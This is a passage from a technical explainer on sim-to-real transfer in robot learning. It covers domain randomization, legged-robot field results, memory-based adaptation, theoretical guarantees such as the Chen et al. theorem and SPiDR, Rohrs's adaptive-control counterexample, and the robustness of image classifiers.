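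Xie and colleagues' advice takes fewer resources to follow than OpenAI's ADR, because a designer can measure a policy's sensitivities in simulation before choosing what to randomize. But like ADR, this check covers only the parameters that the simulator includes. A designer can't test how sensitive a policy is to delay, for example, if the simulator has no setting for delay.

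## Why do some policies work outside their training range?

Randomization covers only effects the simulator includes, but some policies have worked despite real-world effects their simulators lacked. The clearest examples come from legged robots on natural ground.

### Mud, snow and a rubber glove

*Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain* (2020) describes a policy for ANYmal that was trained only on rigid simulated hills, steps and stairs. The policy relied on joint sensors and an inertial sensor, without a camera or laser scanner. The real robots walked through mud, snow, moss, running water, loose rubble and thick vegetation. The study compared the policy with an existing controller that engineers had built from equations of motion.

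| Ground | Learned policy | Existing controller |
|---|---|---|
| Moss | 0.45 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Mud | 0.34 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Vegetation | 0.25 m/s | no result |

The learned policy never failed in the forest, while the existing controller often did. The difference in performance is larger than the difference in measured speeds, because the team measured the existing controller's speed only while it was walking successfully.

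The study gives no number for the forest trials, but it reports that in an underground robotics competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, two robots used the policy in four 60-minute missions without a failure. This is impressive for an unassisted robot, but four missions are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the true chance of failure were 50% per mission, four successes in a row would happen about 6% of the time.

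The team also strapped a 10 kg payload, nearly a quarter of the robot's weight, to an ANYmal that had never carried one in simulation. In tests with ten trials per step height, the robot could still climb steps up to 13.4 cm high. The existing controller could not climb any step with the payload.

*RMA* (rapid motor adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained a policy for the 12 kg Unitree A1, a relatively cheap quadruped. Training included uneven ground but no sinking ground, vegetation or stairs. The robot still never failed on sand, mud, tall grass or a dirt pile. It succeeded in 80% of trials across piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% of trials down the stairs of a hiking trail.

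OpenAI's robot hand also kept turning a Rubik's cube under conditions it had not trained on. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the hand, strapped some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several face rotations and flips in each case. The team did not measure success rates, so these tests show only that the disturbances did not stop the hand immediately. Even without disturbances, its best policy completed the full scramble in only 2 of 10 trials.

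### New causes, familiar consequences

ANYmal had not trained on mud, but it had slipped, stumbled and lost its balance in simulation, where the friction under its feet varied and random pushes hit its body. Its feet had also struck simulated steps, and the policy learned from these collisions to free a trapped foot. The left front foot rises 12.9 cm on flat ground, but after catching on a 16.8 cm step, it rose as high as 22.5 cm and cleared the edge. The policy also reacts when an obstacle hits the shin. A branch can stop a leg much as a step does, so a reflex learned on rigid steps could also free the leg from undergrowth. Training a policy without steps and taking it back to the forest would test this explanation.

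Comparing several new effects on the same policy is a stronger test than looking for a resemblance to the training conditions after a policy has succeeded, because a resemblance is easy to find by then. Dao, Green and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with Cassie, a two-legged robot, in *Sim-to-Real Learning for Bipedal Locomotion Under Unsensed Dynamic Loads*. They trained a memory policy with randomized masses, joint damping and ground friction, but no loads. They then attached different loads in simulation and gave the robot 5,000 sequences of speed and turning commands with each. A sequence counted as a failure if the robot fell. For comparison, they trained a separate policy with each load.

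| Simulated load | Success without load training | Success after training with this load |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | not applicable |
| Cart pulled by ropes | 99.98% | 99.6% |
| Jug of sloshing water | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| Loose 5 kg box on a tray | 53.6% | 71.1% |
| Pole with a 5 kg weight hanging from each end | 0.14% | 95.8% |

The original policy handled the cart and the jug as well as the specially trained policies did, but with the pole it succeeded in only 7 of 5,000 sequences. The simulated robot could carry the pole, since a policy trained with the pole succeeded 95.8% of the time.

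Policies coping better with loads that resemble their training would explain most of this pattern. The jug adds mass, which training had varied, and the sloshing changes the motion only modestly. The cart mainly pulls backwards. With it attached, the average push the original policy could withstand rose from 169 to 209 newtons, which Dao and colleagues attribute to the added inertia. The hanging weights, by contrast, swing in every direction and can twist the robot's body or pull it sideways in time with its steps.

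To predict whether a policy will work with a new load, a designer could record the robot with that load and search the randomized range for the simulator setting that best reproduces the recording. A large remaining error would suggest that the load is unlike anything in training, though the policy might still work.

### Correcting errors without knowing the cause

A robot can sometimes correct for a disturbance without identifying it. The balancing robot from the sensor examples has a controller that shrinks its lean by 10% per step. If something also tips the robot 0.1 degrees further at every step, it settles at a lean of 1 degree. The controller makes the same correction whether the cause is wind, a rucksack or a soft patch of ground.

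Feedback fails if the new effect changes how errors grow. If a load makes the lean grow by 20% per step instead of 5%, the same controller still removes only 15%, so the robot tips further at every step until it falls.

Slow movement gives feedback more time to correct errors. ANYmal's forest speeds were all below 0.5 m/s, and the A1's reward encouraged speeds only up to 0.35 m/s. In the 2026 beach tests, a humanoid trained on rigid ground walked well at up to 1.0 m/s but failed above 1.5 m/s. These robots differ too much for the comparison to isolate the effect of speed. Running the ANYmal policy through the same mud at increasing speeds would be a better test.

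A robot doesn't always have to move slowly to cope with conditions outside its training range. In *ANYmal Parkour* (Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues, 2023), a later ANYmal crossed obstacle courses at up to 2 m/s. It took off for a jump from a box half the size of those it had trained to jump between, and it recovered from heavy slipping. It also changed course when people pulled obstacles away, although nothing had moved in its training scenes. Hoeller and colleagues credit fast reactions and a perception system that quickly corrects its map. Both let the robot respond to a change without identifying the cause.

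The learned policy used feedback, and its training also included recovering from slips and collisions. Feedback alone can't explain its success, because the controller that failed in the forest used feedback too.

### What memory adds

A policy with memory can also infer the dynamics of the system it controls. In 2018, Andrychowicz and colleagues compared three versions of their block-turning policy on a real robot hand, with ten trials each. The first version had memory in both the policy and the value network, a second network that predicts future reward during training. The second had memory only in the value network, and the third had no memory in either.

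| Memory | Median rotations | Individual trials |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and value network | 13 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 |
| Value network only | 3.5 | 15, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 0 |
| Neither | 3 | 15, 8, 6, 5, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 0 |

The policy with memory won 77.5 of 100 pairs of trials against the version with memory only in the value network, and 78.5 against the version with no memory. Both results barely passed the 77 needed for significance, and repairs between the tests may have changed the hand. The policies without memory often got stuck and ran out of time. Without randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally well in simulation, which suggests that memory helps with varying physics and isn't needed for the task itself.

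In simulated tests of the walking robot ANYmal, researchers compared policies with memories ranging from 20 milliseconds to 2 seconds, training five policies at each length. Memory made little difference on slopes. On steps, policies with short memories failed mostly when the hind legs reached the edge. A policy with a longer memory can use what happened to the front legs to lift the hind legs higher. Under a steady sideways push of 50 newtons, two seconds of memory also reduced the robot's drift by 35.5%.

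Kumar and colleagues built this kind of inference into the A1 directly. During training, one network compresses 17 physical quantities, such as payload and friction, into eight numbers for the policy. The real robot cannot measure all of these quantities, so another network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movements and commands. It updates the estimate ten times a second.

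The simulated physics also changed occasionally within a training episode. The physical values had a 0.4% chance of being redrawn; if that applies at each of the policy's 100 steps per second, they changed every 2.5 seconds on average. The A1's policy was therefore trained to adjust to sudden changes, whereas many other policies train with physics that stay constant within each episode.

### Resetting the hand's memory

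Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each to see how the Rubik's cube policy used its memory. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4, so the policy became faster as it gained experience with each simulated hand and cube. The team then changed something after the 10th flip and again after the 30th.

| Change | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| Erase the memory | slower at first, then recovers, with failures staying near zero |
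| Redraw the physics but keep the memory | slower at first and more likely to fail, then recovers |
| Disable a random joint | much more likely to fail, then recovers partly |

The policy did worse when it kept a memory of physics that no longer applied than when it lost its memory. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy was "surprised" and chose actions suited to the old physics. But resampling the physics also changes the cube and hand mid-grip, which could cause failures by itself. Resampling the physics and erasing the memory at the same time would separate the two causes.

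When a joint failed during a trial, the policy never did quite as well afterward as in trials where the joint had been disabled from the start. The team suggests that the policy may have become less able to revise what it had learned about the hand, or that it may have had less practice with the broken joint. Comparing the two groups of trials after equal numbers of flips with the joint disabled would help to decide between these explanations.

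As with the block, small networks could use the policy's memory to predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, and they were right more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, they were right only 50–60% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the networks predicted which of eight equal intervals contained the cube's size, a few seconds of handling reduced the uncertainty from 3 bits to about 2, which is like narrowing eight equally likely intervals to four.

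The uncertainty then stopped falling. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the policy stores only the information it needs. But the cube's movements may provide no more information about its size, or the small networks may have failed to detect some of the information.

All of these changes and measurements were in simulation. On the real hand, the team noticed that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube after struggling with one face for a while. They suspected that holding a nearly still cube for several seconds had made the policy "forget" how the cube moves during a flip, but they didn't measure this.

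### How inference can mislabel a new effect

The A1's estimation network learns by minimizing its squared error on simulated robots. The output that minimizes this error is

$$\hat z(h)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\big[z(\mu)\mid h\big]$$

Here $h$ is the recent history of movements and commands, $\mu$ is a simulated physical setting, $\rho$ is the distribution those settings come from, and $z(\mu)$ is the set of eight numbers for that setting. The best estimate is therefore an average of $z(\mu)$ over the trained settings, with more weight on those that better explain the history. If no trained setting could have produced the history, the formula is undefined, but the network still outputs eight numbers and has no way to indicate that none of the settings fit.

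A policy can misjudge its conditions and still act correctly. If it treats sand as a slope that is hard to climb and lifts its feet higher, the mistake may help. Kumar and colleagues similarly say that the eight numbers don't have to describe the physics correctly, as long as they lead to the right movement. But they also write that training should "encompass what the robot will encounter in the real world". Their success on sand fits this advice only if training needs to cover sand's effects on the robot's movement rather than sand itself.

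Hanging weights show how a label can become harmful. If a robot sways gently from side to side at frequency $f$, weights of total mass $m$ affect its sideways motion like an added mass of

$$m_{\text{apparent}}=\frac{m}{1-(f/f_0)^2}$$

where $f_0$ is the frequency at which the weights swing freely. The formula ignores air resistance. Weights hanging on 25 cm ropes swing about once a second, so for two 5 kg weights:

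| Robot's swaying frequency | Apparent added mass |
|---|---|
| 0.2 Hz | 10.4 kg |
| 0.5 Hz | 13.3 kg |
| 0.8 Hz | 27.8 kg |
| 1.2 Hz | −22.7 kg |
| 1.5 Hz | −8 kg |

During slow movements, the load behaves like 10 kg of solid mass, and a policy trained with varied masses can reasonably treat it that way. This approximation becomes badly wrong when the robot sways faster. Above 1 Hz, the load's apparent mass is negative because the weights pull the body in the direction it is already accelerating. No fixed mass reproduces this behaviour, so the mismatch is in the structure of the simulated dynamics.

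The rope length in this example is assumed, but the frequencies are realistic. Cassie was trained to complete one gait cycle per second at speeds up to 1 m/s, rising to 1.5 per second at 3 m/s. Mislabelling may therefore have contributed to the original policy's failure with the pole. Researchers could test this by reading the policy's memory, as OpenAI did with its cube policy, while the weights swing.

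Training with the pole solved most of the problem in simulation but left a large gap on the real robot:

| Policy | Top speed in simulation | Top speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No load | 3.9 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
| Box on a tray | 2.1 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Pole with hanging weights | 2.5 m/s | 0.8 m/s |

Dao and colleagues also trained policies on all the loads together. One policy trained from scratch succeeded with the pole in 83% of simulated command sequences but failed with it on the real robot. Another, which started from the ordinary walking policy, could carry the pole. They conclude that dynamics randomization is "not enough" for tasks like this.

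### Learning from failures after deployment

If a policy can't infer a new effect, more training might teach it, but the amount of experience required is an obstacle. Dao and colleagues found that learning to carry a load took about 100 million fewer samples when training started from the ordinary walking policy instead of from scratch. At Cassie's 40 commands per second, that difference alone is 29 days of walking. Each round of training used 50,000 samples, or 21 minutes of walking, and at first the robot kept falling under the pole. Training this way is practical in simulation, but the falls could wreck a real robot.

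Some methods need much less real experience because they adjust only a few numbers and leave the policy's network unchanged. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier quadruped method that needed four to eight minutes of real walking to adapt, while theirs needs less than a second. They argue that even a few minutes may be impractical if the robot falls repeatedly while collecting the data.

*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) moves the extra training back into simulation. Its robots plan a series of skills, such as pushing an object or placing it on a shelf. A learned model predicts the result of each skill, for instance that a cup will end up inside a box. If the result differs from the prediction, the robot reconstructs the scene in simulation and repeats the skill there.

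If the simulated skill fails in the same way, the prediction model was wrong. The robot then generates many similar simulated scenes and trains the model on them. Huang and colleagues report that this outperformed several other methods in simulated and real tasks. If the simulated skill gives a different result from the real one, the robot classifies the failure as a sim-to-real gap and doesn't retrain the model on it. More data from the same simulator would probably repeat the error.

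*Fail2Progress* therefore helps with situations that the simulator can reproduce but that were missing from training. Effects that the simulator does not model require a better simulator or real data. The method also assumes that the robot's hardware is undamaged.

Retraining also creates a risk, because a policy that learns to handle one load may get worse at something else. *Physical AI*, another 2026 survey, by Bin Gao and others, recommends validating new network weights before releasing them to a robot. A robot that changes its own policy while working would have to validate the new weights without a test laboratory.

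### Detecting unfamiliar dynamics in time

A monitor could stop the robot when its movements no longer match those expected from training. *Fail2Progress* does something similar, but it checks the result only after each skill has finished. A check at that point may be soon enough to notice a misplaced cup, but it is too late to prevent a fall.

A walking robot needs a check at every control step, so even rare false alarms add up. At 50 checks per second, a monitor makes 180,000 an hour. If each has a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the robot will stop unnecessarily about 1.8 times an hour. Requiring ten suspicious readings in a row would reduce false alarms but add 0.2 seconds of delay. The overloaded robot in the earlier example leans 5% further at each control step despite the controller's corrections, so its lean would grow by another 63% in that time.

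Watching for inconsistent estimates could make detection more reliable. A solid load has the same mass at every walking speed. If a robot's estimate of its load rises from 10 to 28 kg when it starts to sway faster, either the estimate is poor or the load isn't solid. The monitor could then keep the robot at a slow pace, where the original estimate still works.

Stopping is not always safe either. A robot arm on a table can usually hold still, but a two-legged robot in mid-stride has to finish the step and keep its balance. If it is carrying hanging weights, they keep swinging and pulling on its body after its feet stop.

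## What can training on an anticipated range guarantee?

The results so far come from particular robots, so a designer can't tell from them whether the next policy will transfer. A mathematical guarantee could show whether it will, if the guarantee's assumptions hold for the real robot.

### A theorem about randomization

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved a guarantee of this kind in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*. They treat the simulator as a set $\mathcal{U}$ of $M$ possible systems, each with its own physics, and draw one with equal probability for each training episode. The real system $\mathcal{M}^*$ is in the set, but the policy isn't given its identity.

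The theorem bounds how much reward the policy loses on the real system by not knowing its physics in advance:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*}-V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ on the real system, and $V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is that of the best policy for that system. Both terms refer to the real system, so this quantity, unlike the performance gap, is large for a policy that fails everywhere.

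For the policy with the best average reward over the set, Chen and colleagues show that

$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}})=O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the run. $D$ limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other by the best route. The $O$ means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

Because the bound on the total loss grows with the square root of the run's length, ignoring the logarithm, a run 100 times longer raises it only about tenfold, and the bound on the loss per step falls to a tenth. Chen and colleagues also prove that for some sets of systems, every policy must lose an amount that grows with $\sqrt{H}$. If every system in the set behaves clearly differently from every other in at least one situation, the bound on the total loss grows only with the cube of $\log H$.

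These results require a policy with memory. Suppose half of the simulated robots have swapped wires, so that the command "left" moves the arm right. The arm returns to the same position after each push, and each push to the left earns one point. Over 1,000 pushes, a policy without memory loses at least 500 points on one of the two kinds of robot. A policy with memory can use the result of the first push to choose the right command for the rest, and so lose at most one point.

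Muratore and colleagues wrote in 2021 that drawing parameters once per episode was the most common approach but had no rigorous theoretical justification. The theorem provides one, but real projects meet its conditions only in part. It applies to the best possible policy for the set, and a trained network may fall well short of that policy. It also requires that the robot can recover from any state, which is not true of a hand that has dropped its block or a biped that has broken a leg. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition the loss can grow in proportion to $H$.

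Physical parameters usually vary continuously, so the set is infinite. The bound then divides by the probability that training draws a system close to the real one. Doubling the width of one uniform range halves that probability, and doubling ten independent ranges divides it by 1,024. Widening a range that already includes the real robot therefore weakens the guarantee. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, so a policy trained on the wider ranges won't necessarily do a thousand times worse.

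### The step that needs the real robot

The proof for a finite set starts by constructing some policy, however impractical, that loses at most $C$ on every system in the set. The randomized policy has the best average reward, so its average loss is no larger:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\mathcal{M}\in\,\mathcal{U}}\Big(V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}}-V^{\pi_{\text{DR}}}_{\mathcal{M}}\Big)\le C$$

No policy can beat the best one for a system, so none of the terms is negative. The real robot's loss is one of these terms, so it cannot exceed their sum, which is at most $MC$.

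For example, with 20 systems and $C=3$, the losses add up to at most 60, so if the real robot is one of the 20, its loss is at most 60. If the real robot is not in the set, only the last step of the proof fails. The 20 losses still add up to at most 60, but the real robot's loss is no longer one of them, so it could be 1 or 10,000.

The constructed policy has the same weakness. In one version of the proof, it repeatedly compares two candidate systems, collects data in a situation where they differ, and discards the less likely one. When one candidate remains, the policy treats it as the real system, even if the real robot was never among the candidates.

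Widening the training range can cover the real robot's dynamics if the mismatch is parametric, but not if it is structural. The theorem gives no guarantee for a structural mismatch, although the policy may still work, as OpenAI's did on a robot hand manipulating a Rubik's cube.

### Safe in every simulator, unsafe in reality

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a simulator very close to reality is not good enough. The paper scores safety separately from the task. The policy maximizes its reward while keeping its expected total cost, such as damage from collisions, below a fixed limit.

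In their example, a robot chooses once between a bold action and a cautious one, then stays permanently in one of two zones. Each step in the first zone adds one unit of reward and one unit of cost, while steps in the second add neither. In every simulator, the bold action leads to the first zone with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and the cautious action does so with probability $\tfrac12$. In reality, both probabilities are higher by $\varepsilon$.

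Let $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the discount factor be 0.9, so each step counts 10% less than the one before. The total discounted cost of entering the first zone is then $0.9+0.81+\dots=9$. As and colleagues set the limit to the simulated cost of the bold action, which is 4.95 here.

| Action | Chance of the first zone, simulated | Chance, real | Expected cost, simulated | Expected cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
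| Bold | 55% | 60% | 4.95 | 5.40 |
| Cautious | 50% | 55% | 4.50 | 4.95 |

Both actions respect the limit in simulation, and the bold one earns more reward, so the policy learns to take it. On the real robot, the bold action breaks the limit, while the cautious one would have been safe. Because all the simulators give the same outcome probabilities, sampling some of them more often would not change what the policy learns.

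The example works for any positive $\varepsilon$ up to 0.25, so even a simulator arbitrarily close to reality can produce an unsafe policy. However, the violation in this example shrinks with the error. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the limit is 4.509 and the real cost is 4.518. The effect of an error also depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, entering the first zone costs 99 units, and a 5% error in probability adds 4.95 units instead of 0.45.

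When more risk earns more reward, training tends to use up whatever margin the limit allows, so putting the limit exactly where the bold action meets it is less contrived than it may look. A policy at the limit has no margin left to absorb inaccuracies in the simulator.

### A penalty for disagreement

As and colleagues prove that the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus an allowance for model error:

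$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le \mathbb{E}\big[C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_W\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $D_W$ measures how far the simulated outcomes of a command would have to move to match the real ones, and $L$ measures how sharply the expected future cost can change between neighbouring states. In the example, the allowance is 0.45 for either action. The bold action's bound is then 5.40, which is above the limit, while the cautious action's is 4.95, so a policy trained with this allowance would correctly choose the cautious action.

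Nobody can compute $D_W$ without data from the real robot. SPiDR therefore runs several simulators with different parameters from the same state, gives them the same command, and measures the variance $v$ of their predicted next states. Training adds $\lambda v$ to the cost of every step, where $\lambda$ is a weight the designer chooses, so the policy learns to avoid situations in which the simulators' predictions differ.

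Disagreement between simulators is only a proxy for their error, and the two can differ, as in the counterexample. The simulators in it share the same wrong probabilities, so their predictions vary only by chance. The variance is 0.2475 for the bold action and 0.25 for the cautious one, which makes the cautious action look slightly worse. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.001 barely changes either number. The variance therefore contains almost no information about how wrong the simulators are, and $\lambda$ has to compensate.

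The theory behind the penalty gets this information by assuming a known limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical distance, between the real outcomes and the average of the simulated ones. Unlike the analysis by Chen and colleagues, it does not require the real robot to be one of the simulated ones. But the distance is infinite if the real robot can do something that has zero probability in every simulator. The assumption therefore fails for the joint with static friction from the first section, unless the simulator adds enough noise to produce a motionless joint by chance. The theory by As and colleagues also assumes that predictions always vary by some minimum amount, which rules out simulators that all make the same confident mistake.

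They tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped, running each policy five times on the car and ten times on the quadruped. The car's cost rose when it hit obstacles, especially at speed, or left the arena. The quadruped's cost counted the steps in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. On both robots, policies trained with ordinary randomization stayed within the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. The penalty did little harm to performance. The quadruped followed commands about as well as with ordinary randomization, and the car did better because it drove more slowly and overshot its target less.

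With RAMU, a rival method designed for robustness, the quadruped followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. But RAMU trained on a single simulated robot without randomization, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well RAMU and randomization would work together.

In another test, As and colleagues widened the range of a simulated car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The training simulator ignored the forces between tyres and ground, while the test simulator included them. Even with the wider range, ordinary randomization produced a policy that broke the cost limit. Varying the throttle does not teach a policy to handle slipping tyres. In the real-car experiments, they also tried training with a stricter cost limit, down to zero, but this was not enough either. The training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the zero limit even in simulation.

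SPiDR may have succeeded on the car because tyres slip most during fast driving, when simulators with different parameters also disagree most. Penalizing disagreement would then also discourage slipping. Static friction matters most in slow, predictable movements, so the same penalty might miss it. Testing SPiDR on a joint with high static friction could settle this.

The procedure for choosing $\lambda$ also qualifies the claim of safety without real data. The team starts with a large value and lowers it on the real robot until the measured cost comes close to the limit. The first run is safe only if the initial value is large enough, and choosing such a value depends on how well the engineers know the simulator's quality.

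### Rohrs's example

Control engineers studied the same problem long before deep learning. An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, for example as an aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that such a controller must adapt to uncertain parameters and withstand unmodelled dynamics (behaviour its equations leave out). The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) calls the standard assumptions the "ideal case", in which the real system belongs to the set of models used for the design. Chen and colleagues make essentially the same assumption about the simulator.

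By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers worked in the ideal case. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these controllers could become unstable when the real system had a small, fast component missing from the model. In their best-known example, the designer's model and the real system are

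$$G_{\text{model}}(s)=\frac{2}{s+1},\qquad G_{\text{real}}(s)=\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

The extra factor describes a component that reacts about 15 times faster than the rest of the system. At a slow oscillation of 1 radian per second, it adds only 7.5 degrees of phase lag. At 16.1 radians per second, it adds 94 degrees and brings the total lag to 180, so feedback meant to oppose the motion reinforces it. If the controller multiplies the measured output by a gain $k$ and feeds it back with the opposite sign, the model is stable for every positive $k$, but the real system becomes unstable when $k$ exceeds about 17.

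A fixed gain of 5 would cause no trouble. The danger comes from a controller that raises its gain by itself. As a simplified illustration, let the gain grow at a rate equal to the square of the measured output $y$:

$$\dot k=y^2$$

In the model, without disturbances, the output decays and the gain settles. If the sensor reading also contains a vibration of amplitude 0.2, too fast for the feedback to affect, the square of the measured output averages 0.02. The gain then rises by 0.02 per second and passes 17 after about 14 minutes. The controller appears to work until shortly before then.

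The same kind of drift affects the more elaborate controllers that Rohrs and colleagues analysed. Sinusoidal reference signals at certain frequencies, or persistent disturbances at any frequency, can make the gain grow without limit, which eventually excites the dynamics missing from the model.

The journal printed the paper with a note that it had "spurred much discussion" for years, followed by a commentary from the control theorist Karl Åström. Rohrs, Stein and Åström published a positive result the same year in *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985). *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) reports that most of the solutions from the 1980s and 1990s were qualitative or held only locally. Many also required a reference signal varied enough to keep revealing the system's parameters.

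One remedy, called projection, keeps the adapted parameters within fixed limits. In the simplified illustration, a cap of 10 stops the gain well before 17. Hussain and colleagues prove that, with projection, all signals stay bounded from any starting point and for any reference signal, for a class of missing dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, gives a related result for linear systems whose full state the controller can measure. Control can still be inaccurate when all signals are bounded, and an engineer needs some knowledge of the missing dynamics to choose a cap of 10 rather than 20.

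Most learned robot policies are safer than Rohrs's controllers in one respect, because their weights stay fixed after training and a policy with memory therefore cannot raise its gain without limit. It can still settle on a wrong estimate of the physics and respond too strongly or too late. Rohrs's example also shows that a proof of stability, or a short successful trial, is weak evidence about a system outside the assumed set.

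### Classifiers and unforeseen corruptions

Image classification allows much larger tests of the same question, since researchers can apply any distortion to the same thousands of photographs. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and others trained networks on distorted images. The networks beat humans on the distortions they had trained on but did very badly on others. Training with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not even help with another kind of random pixel noise.

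Daniel Kang and others reported a similar pattern in 2019 for adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input computed to make a classifier fail. They tested 32 attacks of five types on networks trained against particular attacks. Robustness to one type of attack did not always carry over to another type, and sometimes it made networks less robust to the other type.

In 2021, Eric Mintun, Alexander Kirillov and Saining Xie used a neural network's internal representations to measure how similar the altered images used in training were to the corruptions in a standard test. Greater similarity generally went with better results. They then built a second test from corruptions unlike those in the first, and several training methods that had done well on the standard test lost much of their advantage. Improvement on a fixed list of corruptions can therefore overstate how much a method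 has improved on corruptions in general.

Other results are more encouraging. Evgenia Rusak and others found in 2020 that carefully tuned training with simple random noise helped against many image corruptions that did not obviously resemble the noise. In 2021 Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi trained classifiers against any change within a limit on how different the image would look to a person. When an attacker could choose any of five attack types absent from training, their classifier was more than twice as accurate as the next best defence.

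The two-legged robot Cassie showed the same pattern, coping with a cart and a jug of water but almost never with hanging weights. In both fields, new conditions cause less trouble when their effects resemble something from training. A robotics team could copy Mintun's design by choosing test loads and surfaces unlike those in the usual trials.

The analogy has limits because a robot's commands change what it senses next, while a classifier's answer does not affect the next photograph. A small error can therefore grow into a fall, but the robot can also notice a slip and correct it. It can learn about a new floor from its first few steps, whereas a standard classifier gets only one image. Adversarial attacks are also selected to do the most harm, unlike physical effects such as friction. Failure rates from attacked classifiers are therefore poor evidence of how often robots will fail.

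### Cover, model, adapt or bound?

Engineers disagree about how to handle unanticipated effects. Supporters of wider variation can cite Nick Jakobi's 1997 hypothesis, quoted by Muratore and colleagues, that "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" simulations are, because controllers that work reliably in them will still transfer. OpenAI's cube-turning hand is the best evidence for a moderate version of this view. SPiDR's simulated car counts against the strong version, because a much wider throttle range did not make up for missing tyre forces.

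Others prefer to make the simulator's physics more accurate, which brings the simulated robots closer to the real one and reduces the allowance that SPiDR needs. Muratore and colleagues reported a consensus in 2021 that greater accuracy alone would not close the reality gap. The quadrupeds that worked with fitted motor models in 2025 did not refute this. They showed that for some tasks an accurate model of a few important parts is enough, although engineers still have to find out which parts those are.

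Adaptation after deployment uses data from the real robot, so it can correct errors that nobody expected, provided the robot keeps working long enough to collect that data. Rohrs's example shows that adaptation can itself cause the failure, so it needs limits that hold even when the model is wrong. One proposal, from As and colleagues, is to combine policies trained in simulation with methods that explore safely on the real system.

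The remaining option is to bound the total error without identifying its sources. Robust control aims to do this. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) describes the field as concerned with tolerating uncertainty, including unmodelled dynamics. SPiDR and Laidlaw's classifiers follow a similar idea. The advantage of this approach is that one bound can cover delay, friction and effects nobody has thought of, as long as their combined size stays below it.

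This guarantee is conservative, and Rohrs's system shows by how much. The relative error is the difference between the real response and the model's, divided by the model's. An engineer who knows the size of this error at every frequency, but not its cause, can prove that any fixed gain below about 17 is stable, which is almost exactly the true limit. An engineer who knows only that the error never exceeds 116% can guarantee stability only for gains up to about 3.

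The engineer also has to estimate the bound. If they test the system only up to 5 radians per second, the largest error they measure will be about 60%. If they then assume that this bound holds at all frequencies, the same calculation will lead them to approve every gain, including those above 17.
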